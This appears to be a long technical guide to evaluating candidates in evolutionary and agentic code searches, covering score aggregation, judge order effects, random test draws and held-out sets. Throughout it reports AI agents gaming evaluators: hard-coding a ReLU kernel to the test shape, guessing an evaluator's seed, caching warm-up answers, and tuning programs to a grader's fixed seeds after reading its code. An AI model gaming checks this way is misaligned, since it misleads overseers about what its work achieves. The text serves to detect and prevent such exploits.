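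| Lexicase, share of selections if D is absent | 25% | 8% | 67% | – |
| Highest score minus lowest | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |

A test in the first orientation alone gives B, C and D the same perfect score and puts the honest candidate last.

The *mean* favors candidates that do well in most orientations, and a high score in one can make up for a low score in another. It ranks B below A but C above A. As with Jakobi's averaged trials, an exploit wins if it works often enough. If it scores 1 where it works and f elsewhere, it beats an honest score of a by working in more than (a − f)/(1 − f) of the orientations. B would have to work in more than half but works in only a quarter, while C needs more than two-thirds and works in three-quarters. Adding orientations in which C works would increase its lead, so the builder has to find more in which it fails.

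The *minimum* favors the candidate with the highest worst-case score, and it rejects C. Its main drawback is sensitivity to noise. Suppose A's true score is 0.70 in every orientation, but each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A's expected minimum is then about 0.60 over four orientations and 0.52 over sixteen, so minimums can't be used to compare candidates tested in different numbers of orientations. One unfairly hard orientation can also decide every comparison. The minimum also gives the search little guidance, since with four orientations, a change that improves only the three better scores leaves it the same.

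A *low quantile*, such as the lower quartile or the tenth percentile, is a compromise that stops a single bad run from deciding the result, but it also lets an exploit fail in a few orientations without penalty. With only four scores, the result depends on how the software defines a quartile. The common method of interpolating between the two lowest scores gives C 0.775, which beats A, while taking the lowest score as the quartile gives C 0.10. Low quantiles make sense only with many more than four orientations.

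*Pass-all* accepts a candidate only if it reaches a threshold in every orientation. It is easy to explain and suits tasks where each answer is simply right or wrong. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.6 it accepts A and D, and at 0.8 it accepts only D, which is the worst possible outcome. It also gets stricter with more orientations. A candidate that passes each one independently 95% of the time will pass all of twenty only 36% of the time. Some tolerance is necessary with language models in particular. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) found that even the most stable model had a stability rate of only 79.6% under changes to the problems that should not have mattered.

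Lexicase selection, a way for an evolutionary search to choose parents, considers test scores one at a time instead of combining them. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) describes the steps. To choose each parent, the search shuffles the tests and starts with the whole population. It keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first test, then the best of those on the next test, and stops when one remains. If several remain after all the tests, it picks one at random. A common variant also keeps candidates that score close to the best.

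When the population is A, B and C, the outcome depends on which orientation comes first. A wins immediately if it is the one where C fails, and C wins if it is either of the two where only C scores 1.0. If B and C tie, the next orientation decides between them, and C wins two times out of three. Overall, the probability of becoming the parent is 1/4 for A, 1/12 for B and 2/3 for C. If D is added to the population, it wins every time.

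Lexicase selection would be a poor final judge for keeping exploits out, because it favours specialists, which *Particularity* (2023) describes as sometimes "atrociously bad" on many tests. But specialists can be valuable for finding solutions. In experiments on eight programming problems, Helmuth and colleagues removed the candidates with the worst total scores before each round of selection. On all eight, the more candidates they removed, the fewer solutions lexicase selection found. Doing the same to a method that ranks candidates by total score made no significant difference. In one earlier run, 45 correct programs appeared in the same generation, all children of a program whose total score was in the worst quarter. A candidate like C may contain most of a real solution or only an exploit, and its scores aren't enough to tell which it is.

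Lexicase selection works poorly when tests conflict or fail to separate candidates. Stanton and Moore evolved robots to climb walls and also to carry a loose box, which requires a steady body and small steps. The robots carried the box well but could climb only low walls. Orientations of a single test should conflict less, because a correct candidate does equally well in all of them. Candidates are more likely to tie. Targets straight ahead eliminated few of Stanton and Moore's robots, while targets at the far left and far right eliminated the most, so a builder who can run only a few tests should choose orientations like those.

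A search can use more than one of these rules. The mean or lexicase selection can guide the search, because both reward partial progress, and the minimum or pass-all can decide which candidates to accept. The difference between a candidate's highest and lowest scores is worth recording whichever rule the search uses, because it flags B and C for somebody to examine.

None of the rules rejects D. Its four scores are the same as those of a perfect genuine solution, so no rule that uses only those scores can tell the two apart. To distinguish them, the tester has to change the test in a way that affects D or examine directly how D works.

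### The order in which an AI judge reads

Changing the orientation can also correct for a flaw in the evaluator. Many evaluators now use a language model to pick the best of several answers, and the model's choice often depends on their order. The usual remedy is *cyclic rotation*, in which the model reads the answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and the evaluator averages the results.

*Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, November 2026) identifies which order effects rotation removes. Each answer appears once in each position, so any preference for a particular position, such as the first, cancels out. Rotation does not remove what Yuan and Yuan call a *precedence cycle*, in which A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A.

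In ABC, A comes before B and B before C, so two of the three advantages apply. Two also apply in BCA and CAB. Since the effect is equally strong in all three orders, averaging them does not reduce it. Only one advantage applies in each of the reversed orders CBA, ACB and BAC, so the judge has to read some of these for the effect to cancel.

Reading every possible order would do this, but four answers have 24 orders and six have 720. Yuan and Yuan recommend a *Williams square*, a set of orders that statisticians devised in the 1940s for experiments in which one treatment can affect the next. A Williams square for four answers needs four orders, the same number as rotation.

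| Cyclic rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|
| ABCD | ABDC |
| BCDA | BCAD |
| CDAB | CDBA |
| DABC | DACB |

Both sets put each answer in each position once, but under rotation A comes before B in three of the four orders, and A and C are never adjacent. The Williams square contains the reverse of each of its orders, so every answer comes before every other answer exactly twice. Every pair is also adjacent exactly twice. Using the square therefore removes position preferences, precedence cycles and effects that depend on which answers are adjacent, leaving only more complicated order effects. The same construction works for any even number of answers. With an odd number K, balancing both positions and reversals takes at least 2K orders, and the K rotations plus their reverses achieve this minimum.

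Yuan and Yuan tested this on seven open models answering multiple-choice questions with six options. Averaging over rotations left between 4.5% and 13.5% of the variance due to order, depending on the model. Williams squares left between 2.0% and 6.6%. They left less than rotation for every model, and also for all five models that judged sets of four answers. It is less certain that precedence cycles explain the improvement, because the preregistered test of that explanation, on the model where it looked most promising, did not reach significance.

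The theory implies that a check for order effects in a judge will miss whatever averaging over the same orders fails to remove. On average, the total order effect equals the disagreement across a set of orders plus the effect that remains after averaging over them. A judge with a strong precedence cycle and no other order effect would give the same judgment in every rotation, just as candidate D scores the same in every orientation.

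Removing order effects improves a judge's consistency more than its accuracy. In the multiple-choice tests, the share of questions that a model got right from all four sampled starting orders rose by 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points when Williams squares replaced rotation. Average accuracy rose by only 0.69 points and missed the threshold that Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. When Llama-3.1 judged sets of answers whose order affected its choice, its verdicts changed less often (19.7% of the time, down from 23.5%), but its accuracy rose by just 0.06 points.

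## Drawing fresh conditions during the search

A search runs for many rounds, so the builder also has to decide whether to keep the same conditions throughout. A *fixed panel* tests every candidate in every round on the same scenarios, while *fresh draws* are new scenarios that the evaluator picks at random each round. A fixed panel makes scores easy to compare, but the search can fit its candidates to those particular scenarios. Fresh draws prevent this but make the scores noisier, so a mediocre candidate can win because it got easy conditions by chance.

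### How large a fixed panel has to be

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how many scenarios it takes to stop a search from memorising them. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number called a *seed*, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers trained some neural networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a new level in every episode (one attempt at the game). Then they tested every network on new levels from the same generator.

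| Levels used in training | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| A new one every episode | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

All the networks trained for 256 million time steps, enough for a network with unlimited levels to play about two million of them. At that rate, a network with only 100 levels plays each one about 20,000 times, so it can learn every layout separately. It scores 99% on those levels but fails a third of new ones.

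The panel size needed depends on the candidate and the task. With 4,000 levels, the larger network scored two points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the small one scored twelve points worse. In a maze game, scores on training and new mazes didn't match until the training set reached 128,000 mazes. A builder therefore can't rely on another project's panel size and has to measure both scores as the panel grows.

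Fresh draws are the safer choice when scenarios are easy to generate. They gave the best scores on new levels for both CoinRun networks, in the mazes, and in a harder game with several coins per level. In the harder game, they also raised the training score from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which lets the agent learn skills gradually. A fixed panel is still reasonable when each condition is hard to set up, as with the five chips that Thompson kept at different temperatures and voltages.

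### Why lucky candidates win

Reinforcement learning makes a small adjustment after each batch of episodes, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out over millions of episodes. An evolutionary search, or a coding agent that keeps the best of its attempts, chooses winners from far fewer scores, so luck has a large effect on which candidates it keeps.

Suppose a round has 100 candidates, and call a candidate's average score over all possible conditions its true quality. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0.60 across the candidates and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a single run in random conditions adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both are normally distributed, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.10²), or about 0.112. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured score averages about 0.88.

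On average, only one fifth of that lead is real. This share is the variance in true quality divided by the total variance, or 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.10²). The winner's true quality is therefore about 0.66, while that of the best candidate in the group is about 0.73. Averaging m runs divides the variance of the noise by m.

| Runs per candidate | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
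| 4 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Testing more candidates makes the overstatement worse. With 1,000 candidates and one run each, the winner scores 0.96 but has a true quality of 0.67. The top score rises by 0.08, of which less than 0.02 is real improvement.

Noise especially helps exploits that work only in some conditions, because their scores vary so much. In the earlier example, the honest candidate A always scores 0.70, while the exploit B scores 1.0 in a quarter of conditions and 0.4 in the rest, so B beats A a quarter of the time in a single random condition. If the evaluator averages 20 random conditions, B wins only 0.4% of the time. But if the population contains 100 copies of B and each gets its own 20 conditions, the chance that at least one beats A is about a third.

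### Shared draws, repeated runs and a second score

The remedy that takes the least compute is to draw the conditions once per round and give every candidate the same ones. The hundred copies of B then all get the same score, so they beat A in only 0.4% of rounds instead of a third. Sharing conditions also keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. Suppose the difficulty of a draw shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, and this shift has a standard deviation of 0.10 across draws. Separate draws then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 to the difference between two candidates' scores, while shared draws add none.

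A shared draw of conditions can still favor one candidate by chance, so the conditions need to change in later rounds. Changing them makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, since one round may be easier than another. A candidate that survives from an earlier round therefore has to run again under the new conditions, or one lucky score can keep it in the population indefinitely.

In *Robust optimization through neuroevolution*, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2019) combined these precautions with repeated runs. In their main experiment, a neural network pushed a cart back and forth to balance two poles hinged to its top. Each run started the cart and poles at random positions and speeds, and the score was the share of 1,000 time steps for which everything stayed within limits.

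Repeated runs use computing time that could go to new candidates. Pagliuca and Nolfi limited every search to 32 million runs, which allows at most 32,000 candidates at 1,000 runs each. With an algorithm called xNES, final performance was 0.09 with one run per candidate, 0.57 with 20, 0.61 with 100 and 0.52 with 1,000. The best number of runs per candidate varied widely between algorithms. The simplest algorithm did best with ten, while CMA-ES, a widely used method, did best with 200.

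They also re-scored each round's winner on a separate set of 500 starting conditions and used those scores to choose the final network. The set stayed the same throughout, so winners from different rounds could be compared. In a fair number of runs, the best network appeared in the middle of the search or even near the beginning, so testing only the final population would have missed it.

Choosing the highest of many second scores again overstates the winner's performance. The overstatement is small, because for a score between 0 and 1, the average of 500 independent runs has a standard error of at most 0.022. To publish an unbiased figure, a builder can run the chosen candidate again on new seeds and report that score whatever it is.

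### How often to change the conditions

Pagliuca and Nolfi also varied how long they used each set of 20 starting conditions. The table shows the final networks' average performance on the separate set of 500.

| Search algorithm | Conditions never change | Change every 25 rounds | Change every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple evolutionary strategy | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| CMA-ES | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
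| xNES | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| sNES | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| NEAT | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Changing the conditions helped every algorithm except NEAT, which also evolves the structure of its networks. With a fixed panel, the simple strategy produced networks that balanced the poles for only 4% of the time from new starting positions. It did best when each set of conditions lasted for 10 to 50 rounds, probably because the search had time to improve before the conditions changed. CMA-ES also did better with slower changes. xNES works in a similar way to CMA-ES but did best with new conditions every round, so the type of algorithm is a poor guide to how often the conditions should change, and a short trial of several rates is worthwhile.

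One experiment in a car-racing simulator tested each candidate driver from three starting positions, which changed every 20 rounds. This was enough for four of the five algorithms to produce a better driver than the best hand-written one. The final check used new starting positions on the same track, so it doesn't show how the drivers would perform on a different one.

### Coins that were always on the right

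Researchers who train robots in simulation use *domain randomisation*, which is related to Jakobi's method and draws new values for properties of the simulated world during training. But any property the generator doesn't vary stays the same in every draw.

The CoinRun generator always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running right and collecting the coin had earned the same reward, and running right is apparently easier to learn. Training on more levels from the same generator would not have separated the two.

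Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and reported that agents trained with coins spread across the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins placed anywhere else.

The failure can be hard to see in the scores because a randomly placed coin often lies on the agent's way to the right. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels, but this was only 3.63 percentage points above the paper's baseline. Even that margin may merely reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental collection by measuring how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see.

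The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. In a maze task, the cheese was originally always in the top right corner. When it was instead placed at random within a gradually larger region around that corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, long after the corner had stopped being reliable.

It also does not carry over to searches that use few scenarios. An agent that misses 41% of the moved coins loses only 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8%, of the available reward. Reinforcement learning can detect such a small difference over hundreds of millions of steps. An evolutionary search that tests candidates on 20 random levels could not detect it in 67% of its rounds (0.98²⁰), because those rounds would contain no moved coin.

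The builder can avoid this by setting a quota, for example four moved coins in every 20 levels. Pagliuca and Nolfi mention a more general technique called Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the range of each condition. The builder can also favour conditions in which a candidate falls furthest short of the best achievable score, a difference known as *regret*. The search then draws a rare condition more often if the candidate does badly in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this idea to the same kind of failure.

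### A program that studied its opponent

Test conditions can also repeat within a single evaluation. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined records of AI agents working on 15 benchmarks and found an example in CoreWars, a game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The task was to write one robust warrior. The evaluator played the warrior against each opponent for 100 consecutive rounds under identical conditions, and let it keep a small private memory between rounds.

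The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, took advantage of this with a warrior that alternated between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, recorded which one won more often, and used that one for the rest of the block. The agent had also tuned the warrior against the exact command the grader would run.

A made-up example shows how much this can help. Suppose one strategy beats half the opponents 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and another strategy does the reverse. Either strategy alone wins 50% of rounds overall. A warrior that spends ten rounds testing which works better and then picks correctly wins 77%.

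Shao and colleagues recommend randomising the opponents and seeds and resetting the memory between rounds, which removes the record of earlier rounds. If the evaluator mixed the opponents at random without resetting the memory, the warrior could still keep a record, but it would learn only which strategy was better on average, and in the example neither strategy is better. The warrior broke no explicit rule, and adapting to an opponent is a real skill. Whether to remove that ability depends on whether the builder wants a warrior that can adapt over many rounds or one that is strong from the start.

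Random draws also have to be unpredictable. Shao and colleagues describe a deliberately constructed test in which an agent repeatedly chose between options with unknown rewards. The environment was random but started from a seed the agent could guess. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round exactly, then calculated the hidden rewards and chose the best option every time, raising its score from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0. Taking the seed from a cryptographic source would prevent this, because there would be far too many possible values to search. It wouldn't help if the evaluator kept reusing the same seeds, a weakness that agents exploited in another benchmark, EdgeBench.

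### GPU kernels and their test inputs

AI models now write many *GPU kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy calculation in machine learning on graphics chips. *KernelBench* (2025) is a set of 250 tasks in which a model has to replace code written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with faster code. Each task specifies the inputs, which are large arrays of numbers. The standard test fills these arrays with new random numbers, but always between 0 and 1.

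*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can exploit that range. One task is to speed up ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input array had the exact dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The test contains no negative numbers, so the answer was always right, and the kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. As in CoinRun, drawing new random numbers from the same range can't expose the exploit, because it works for every positive number.

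Zhang and colleagues added versions of the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. For 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed the extended one. The negated inputs exposed the most failures. Some failures were ordinary mistakes, such as a formula that loses accuracy for larger numbers. On the simplest group of problems, the extra tests reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. Its average over all problems fell from 1.43 to 0.88, but most of that drop came from comparing its kernels with a faster PyTorch setting.

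Two AI models then read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and Zhang and colleagues judged four of those to be real hacks. There were probably more bad kernels, since one model flagged eight others that used wrong algebra but came close enough to the right answer to pass.

Rescaling the inputs missed some errors. One kernel was supposed to combine each of about a billion entries with the label for its column and then average the results, but it used the label for the entry's row instead. When the inputs are independent random numbers, both calculations give almost the same average, whatever the scale or sign. Inputs with a pattern, such as larger numbers in some columns than in others, could expose the error.

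Another kernel multiplies a row of 32,768 numbers one after another and stops when the product reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues count it as a hack. Its answers are right for ordinary numbers, because a product that has reached zero stays there, but its speed depends on the inputs. The evaluator timed kernels only on numbers between 0 and 1, which shrink the product to zero within about 150 steps. It used the extra inputs only to check correctness, so it couldn't detect that the 4.3-fold speedup would disappear on numbers close to 1. An evaluator that scores speed has to vary its timing inputs as well.

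Researchers disagree about whether to vary the size and shape of the arrays. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) recommends testing at randomly drawn shapes that did not appear in the search. Zhang and colleagues keep the shapes fixed, because writing a kernel for one size is a normal way to make it faster. One legitimate kernel, written by GPT-5.5, ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because it had a loop for exactly 64 channels. The choice should depend on the intended use, so a kernel that people will run at many sizes has to be tested at those sizes. New shapes alone would not have caught the ReLU kernel, though, because it contained a proper implementation for every shape except the one in the test.

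Sakana AI faced several of these problems. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that its evolutionary system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49x when they removed compromised tasks. Exploits account for only part of that difference. The researchers removed most of the compromised tasks because the original PyTorch code was inefficient, so a correct kernel could easily beat it. Their replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states.

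A program can also exploit repeated inputs. In another constructed test from Shao and colleagues, the evaluator ran a program a few times to warm up the machine and then timed it on the same inputs. The program stored its answers during the warm-up, so the timed run only looked them up, taking about 0.009 milliseconds. Using new inputs for the timed run would prevent this. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for another type of AI chip, has optional settings for using new inputs and changing the memory addresses. It also keeps some test cases hidden.

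Fresh inputs would have done little about the flaw that embarrassed Sakana in February 2025. The company had announced speedups of 10 to 100 times that outsiders could not reproduce. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), it then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let kernels avoid the correctness check. *Kernel Contracts* treats the case as a missing test on new shapes, which would explain kernels with hard-coded answers but not kernels that avoid the check.

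*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a memory flaw in KernelBench. The evaluator ran the PyTorch version first, and the kernel then received the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. As a result, a kernel that calculated only part of the result passed. New inputs don't fix this, because the evaluator calculates a new correct answer each time and leaves it in the same place. Running the kernel before the PyTorch version, or overwriting the memory between the two, would remove the leftover answer.

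## Setting aside scenarios the search never sees

Drawing fresh scenarios makes it hard for a search to overfit to specific tests, but every score still influences which candidates survive. The builder therefore also needs held-out tests to measure how good the winner is.

A held-out test must play no part in the search, so hiding its content is not enough. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote programs that pack items into bins as the items arrive. The agents could not read the 100 item sequences that the evaluator used, but they received a score for every program they submitted and built on the best ones, which made those sequences visible tests. Peng and colleagues checked the results on 100 new sequences and 20 published ones, none of which had been used in the search.

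### Building the set

The builder should split the scenarios before the search starts, because a scenario no longer counts as unseen once it has affected which candidates survive. If the data come with an official test set, the search can use part of the training data instead. *EVIL* (2026), which evolves programs to make predictions from event sequences and time series, does this and also reports results on datasets that the search never used.

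Closely related scenarios belong on the same side of the split. If a builder has 100 scenarios in four orientations each and holds out 20% of the 400 tests at random, the chance that a held-out test's three other orientations are all held out too is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the held-out tests would have a rotated copy among the tests the search sees. Splitting the 100 scenarios first and rotating them afterwards avoids this.

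Public tests may have been in an AI model's training data. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) addresses this by including ten programming contests held between April and September 2026, after the published knowledge cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study. The researchers also froze their search method before trying it on these contests, so they could not tune the method to them.

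Next, the builder should run a known-correct solution on every held-out scenario. If it fails one, the scenario may be broken, the expected answer may be wrong, or the evaluator may enforce a requirement that isn't in the task. The builder should repair or drop such scenarios before running any candidate on them, because dropping tests after seeing which candidates fail them lets the builder choose the result. Weimer suggests trying an empty program on the visible tests, and it should fail the held-out scenarios too.

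Comparing the reference solution's scores on the two sets also shows whether they are equally hard. If it scores 0.80 on the visible tests and 0.72 on the held-out ones, a candidate that exploits nothing may well lose a similar amount. Many optimisation problems have no known correct solution, but an established method can serve as the reference. For bin packing, Peng and colleagues used Best Fit, which puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space.

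The files then have to be stored where the search cannot read them. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines three barriers for AI coding agents. The prompt forbids reading the evaluator, software blocks attempts to open its files, and the evaluator runs as a separate service where the benchmark allows it. The agent receives only its score, some summary metrics and whether its program was valid.

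The candidate program could also leak the test inputs, because it has to receive them to run. It could print statistics about the inputs, or put them in an error message, for the agent to read. Peng and colleagues therefore withhold all printed output. When a program crashes, the agent is given the type of error and its location, but not the full message. They didn't isolate the programs at the operating-system level, so a program might still have leaked the inputs by saving them to a file.

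People can also leak information from the held-out tests into the search. A researcher who sees a poor held-out score, adjusts the prompt and restarts the search has used the held-out tests to guide it. Under the strictest rule, one person runs the held-out tests once, on a final candidate chosen beforehand. Looser rules allow more rounds of scoring, but each extra round can leak a little information, even if nobody reads the tests.

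### Choosing what the held-out tests contain

Held-out tests can differ from the visible ones in three main ways, and each exposes a different kind of failure.

| Design | Held-out scenarios | What they can expose | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-distribution | New examples from the same source | Memorised answers and settings tuned to particular scenarios | Reliance on anything that all the scenarios share |
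| Shifted | Examples from deliberately different conditions | Reliance on a shared feature that the builder changed | Reliance on a shared feature that stayed the same |
| Combined features | Features that the visible tests cover one at a time, now together | Separate handling of each visible case | Exploits that also work on the combinations |

The usual way to get same-distribution tests is to split one collection of scenarios at random. Let V be a candidate's average score on the visible tests, H its score on the held-out ones, and U its score in real use. The visible score then overstates the candidate's real performance by

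V − U = (V − H) + (H − U).

A random split measures only V − H, which comes from fitting particular scenarios. It can't measure H − U, which comes from differences between the collection and real use, because both halves of the split share those differences. The original CoinRun levels all had the coin at the right-hand end, so the agents that ran right and ignored the coin would do equally well on both halves of any random split of those levels, and V − H would be zero however many levels the builder held out.

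New random seeds have the same limitation. Peng and colleagues also had agents write scheduling rules for a simulated workshop, and scored the rules in five situations with different machine workloads and deadlines. The held-out tests used the same five situations with new seeds. As Peng and colleagues point out, this tests the rules on new streams of jobs but not in new situations, so a rule that suits only those five would still score well.

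Shifted tests can reveal such a rule, but only if the builder changes the right condition. The obvious place to start is the list of conditions that a correct candidate shouldn't rely on. *AdaEva* (2026), which studies how many tests to run on each candidate during a search, evaluates the resulting algorithms on held-out instances from a different distribution. If all the held-out scenarios are shifted, however, a low score is hard to interpret, because the candidate may have fitted the visible scenarios or the new conditions may simply be harder. Adding a held-out set from the original distribution helps distinguish these explanations.

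Combined-feature tests suit tasks with a written specification, and the SpecBench benchmark uses them. If the visible tests for a calculator task cover brackets, negative numbers and powers separately, a program with a special routine for each case could pass them all and still get (−2)² wrong. Ten features give 45 pairs to choose from. These tests are easier to justify than many shifted ones because every feature in them already appears in the visible tests. The specification must define what each combination should do, and running the reference solution is a good way to check the expected answers.

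### Repaired programs and a second set of tests

Automated program repair offers some of the clearest evidence that passing the visible tests can be a poor guide to whether a program is correct. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs, written by students in an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and the researchers generated most of the other with KLEE, a tool that looks for inputs that exercise every branch of the instructor's solution.

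They let GenProg and a simpler tool, TrpAutoRepair, repair programs using the instructor's tests, then ran the generated tests on every patch that had passed. For both tools, the median patch passed 75% of the generated tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break working behaviour than to fix anything.

Qi and colleagues found that most of the patches for bugs in large, real programs were wrong too. They counted a patch as correct only if it removed the fault, and they had a test that exposed each incorrect patch.

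| Repair system | Bugs with a patch that passed the given tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair (another name for TrpAutoRepair) | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 27 | 3 |

For 80% to 89% of the bugs in each row, none of the passing patches was correct. Kali, which Qi and colleagues built for comparison, can only remove functionality, yet it did at least as well as the other three. These figures look worse than a median of 75%, partly because the measures differ, since a patch that passes three-quarters of the held-out tests is still incorrect. Qi and colleagues also wrote some of their tests after examining the patches, which makes the tests better at finding faults, but a builder can't do this in advance.

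The source of the held-out tests turned out to matter a great deal. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two sets, so that the generated tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests checked it, the patches did much worse. One case shows why. Students had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers, and the generated tests for it used these six inputs:

(0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1), (0, 2, 3)

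Only one of the six tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median. GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number in nearly all cases where the second is smaller than the first. The patch passes all six tests, so no random split of them could have exposed the error. The instructor's tests include all six orders of three different numbers, and the patch gets two of those wrong, while the student's faulty program got only one wrong. For (6, 2, 8), the patch returns 8 instead of 6.

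A builder who doesn't know how the visible tests are biased can ask someone else to write the held-out tests, or produce them by a different method. Two people are unlikely to leave out exactly the same things, although they may share a misunderstanding of the task. Combining candidates is a poor substitute. Smith and colleagues combined several patches for the same bug by taking a vote on each answer, but this hardly helped because the patches were too similar.

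The students had also worked with hidden tests. A grading program reported only how many of the instructor's tests their code passed, and they could resubmit without limit before the deadline. Their final programs also failed some of the generated tests, and did not differ significantly from the tools' patches. Ordinary mistakes could explain this result as well as repeated feedback could, but it is another reason not to treat a hidden test as a held-out one.

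Writing a second set of tests takes a lot of work without a reference solution to supply the answers. Yang (2017) describes Opad, a filter that takes less work because it generates new inputs and checks only for crashes and memory errors. On 45 bugs from seven large systems, Opad rejected 321 (75%) of 427 patches that had overfitted their tests. It misses programs that return wrong answers without a crash or memory error, so it would not have caught the median patch.

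### When agents can read the evaluator

Ai and colleagues tested what happens when AI agents can read the evaluator's source code. Their experiment can also be used to compare same-distribution and shifted tests directly. The agents had to write a program that removes noise from a signal. The original evaluator uses one fixed signal from each of five families, such as a series of steps or a random walk. Its score combines smoothness, tracking error and three other measures.

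The experiment covered three agent systems: the researchers' own EvoTrias, the existing system CORAL with one agent, and CORAL with four agents. In the exposed setting, the agents could open the evaluator's code, including the five test signals, and their prompts encouraged them to read it. In the protected setting, the prompts forbade opening the code and software blocked access to it. Each system ran three times in each setting.

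Ai and colleagues then scored the final programs on two held-out sets. The same-distribution set had 25 new signals from the same five families, with the same general type of noise. The shifted set had 20 signals from ten families, five of them new, and included several other types of noise. It also removed two clues found in the original evaluator, where each family had its own signal length and the window size setting was always 20.

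| System | Evaluator's code | Original signals | Same-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

On average, exposure raised the score by 0.093 on the original signals, 0.052 on the same-distribution tests and only 0.009 on the shifted ones. More than half of the gain carried over to new signals from the same distribution, but only about a tenth carried over to the shifted signals. Someone testing only on the same distribution would have missed this drop. The protected programs averaged almost the same on all three sets (0.702, 0.698 and 0.704), so the held-out signals were probably not much harder in themselves.

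In the exposed CORAL runs, for example, one program identified which of the five families a signal belonged to and applied a procedure tuned for that family. According to a comment in its code, the tuning was done against the grader's fixed seeds. The program scored 0.809 on the original signals, 0.784 on the same-distribution tests and 0.688 on the shifted ones. The same-distribution score probably fell so little because new signals from a familiar family could still get the right procedure.

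The same program also contained a trick that neither held-out set could expose. Part of the score depends on how far the end of the output lags behind the latest input. The program copied the last raw input value into the last position of its output, which made that lag zero. All three sets used the same scoring code, so this was an invariant exploit. CORAL with one agent kept an advantage of 0.066 on the shifted tests, and some of that may have come from tricks like this rather than better filtering.

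The other two systems scored 0.020 lower on the shifted tests when they could read the evaluator, which is too small a difference to prove that exposure did harm. In another experiment in the same paper, three runs of EvoTrias with a protected evaluator averaged 0.760 on the original signals, compared with 0.733 here, and that difference is larger than 0.020. The shrinking advantage is more convincing, because for every system it was largest on the original signals, smaller on the same-distribution tests and smallest on the shifted ones. The experiment didn't test how often agents would read the evaluator without encouragement.

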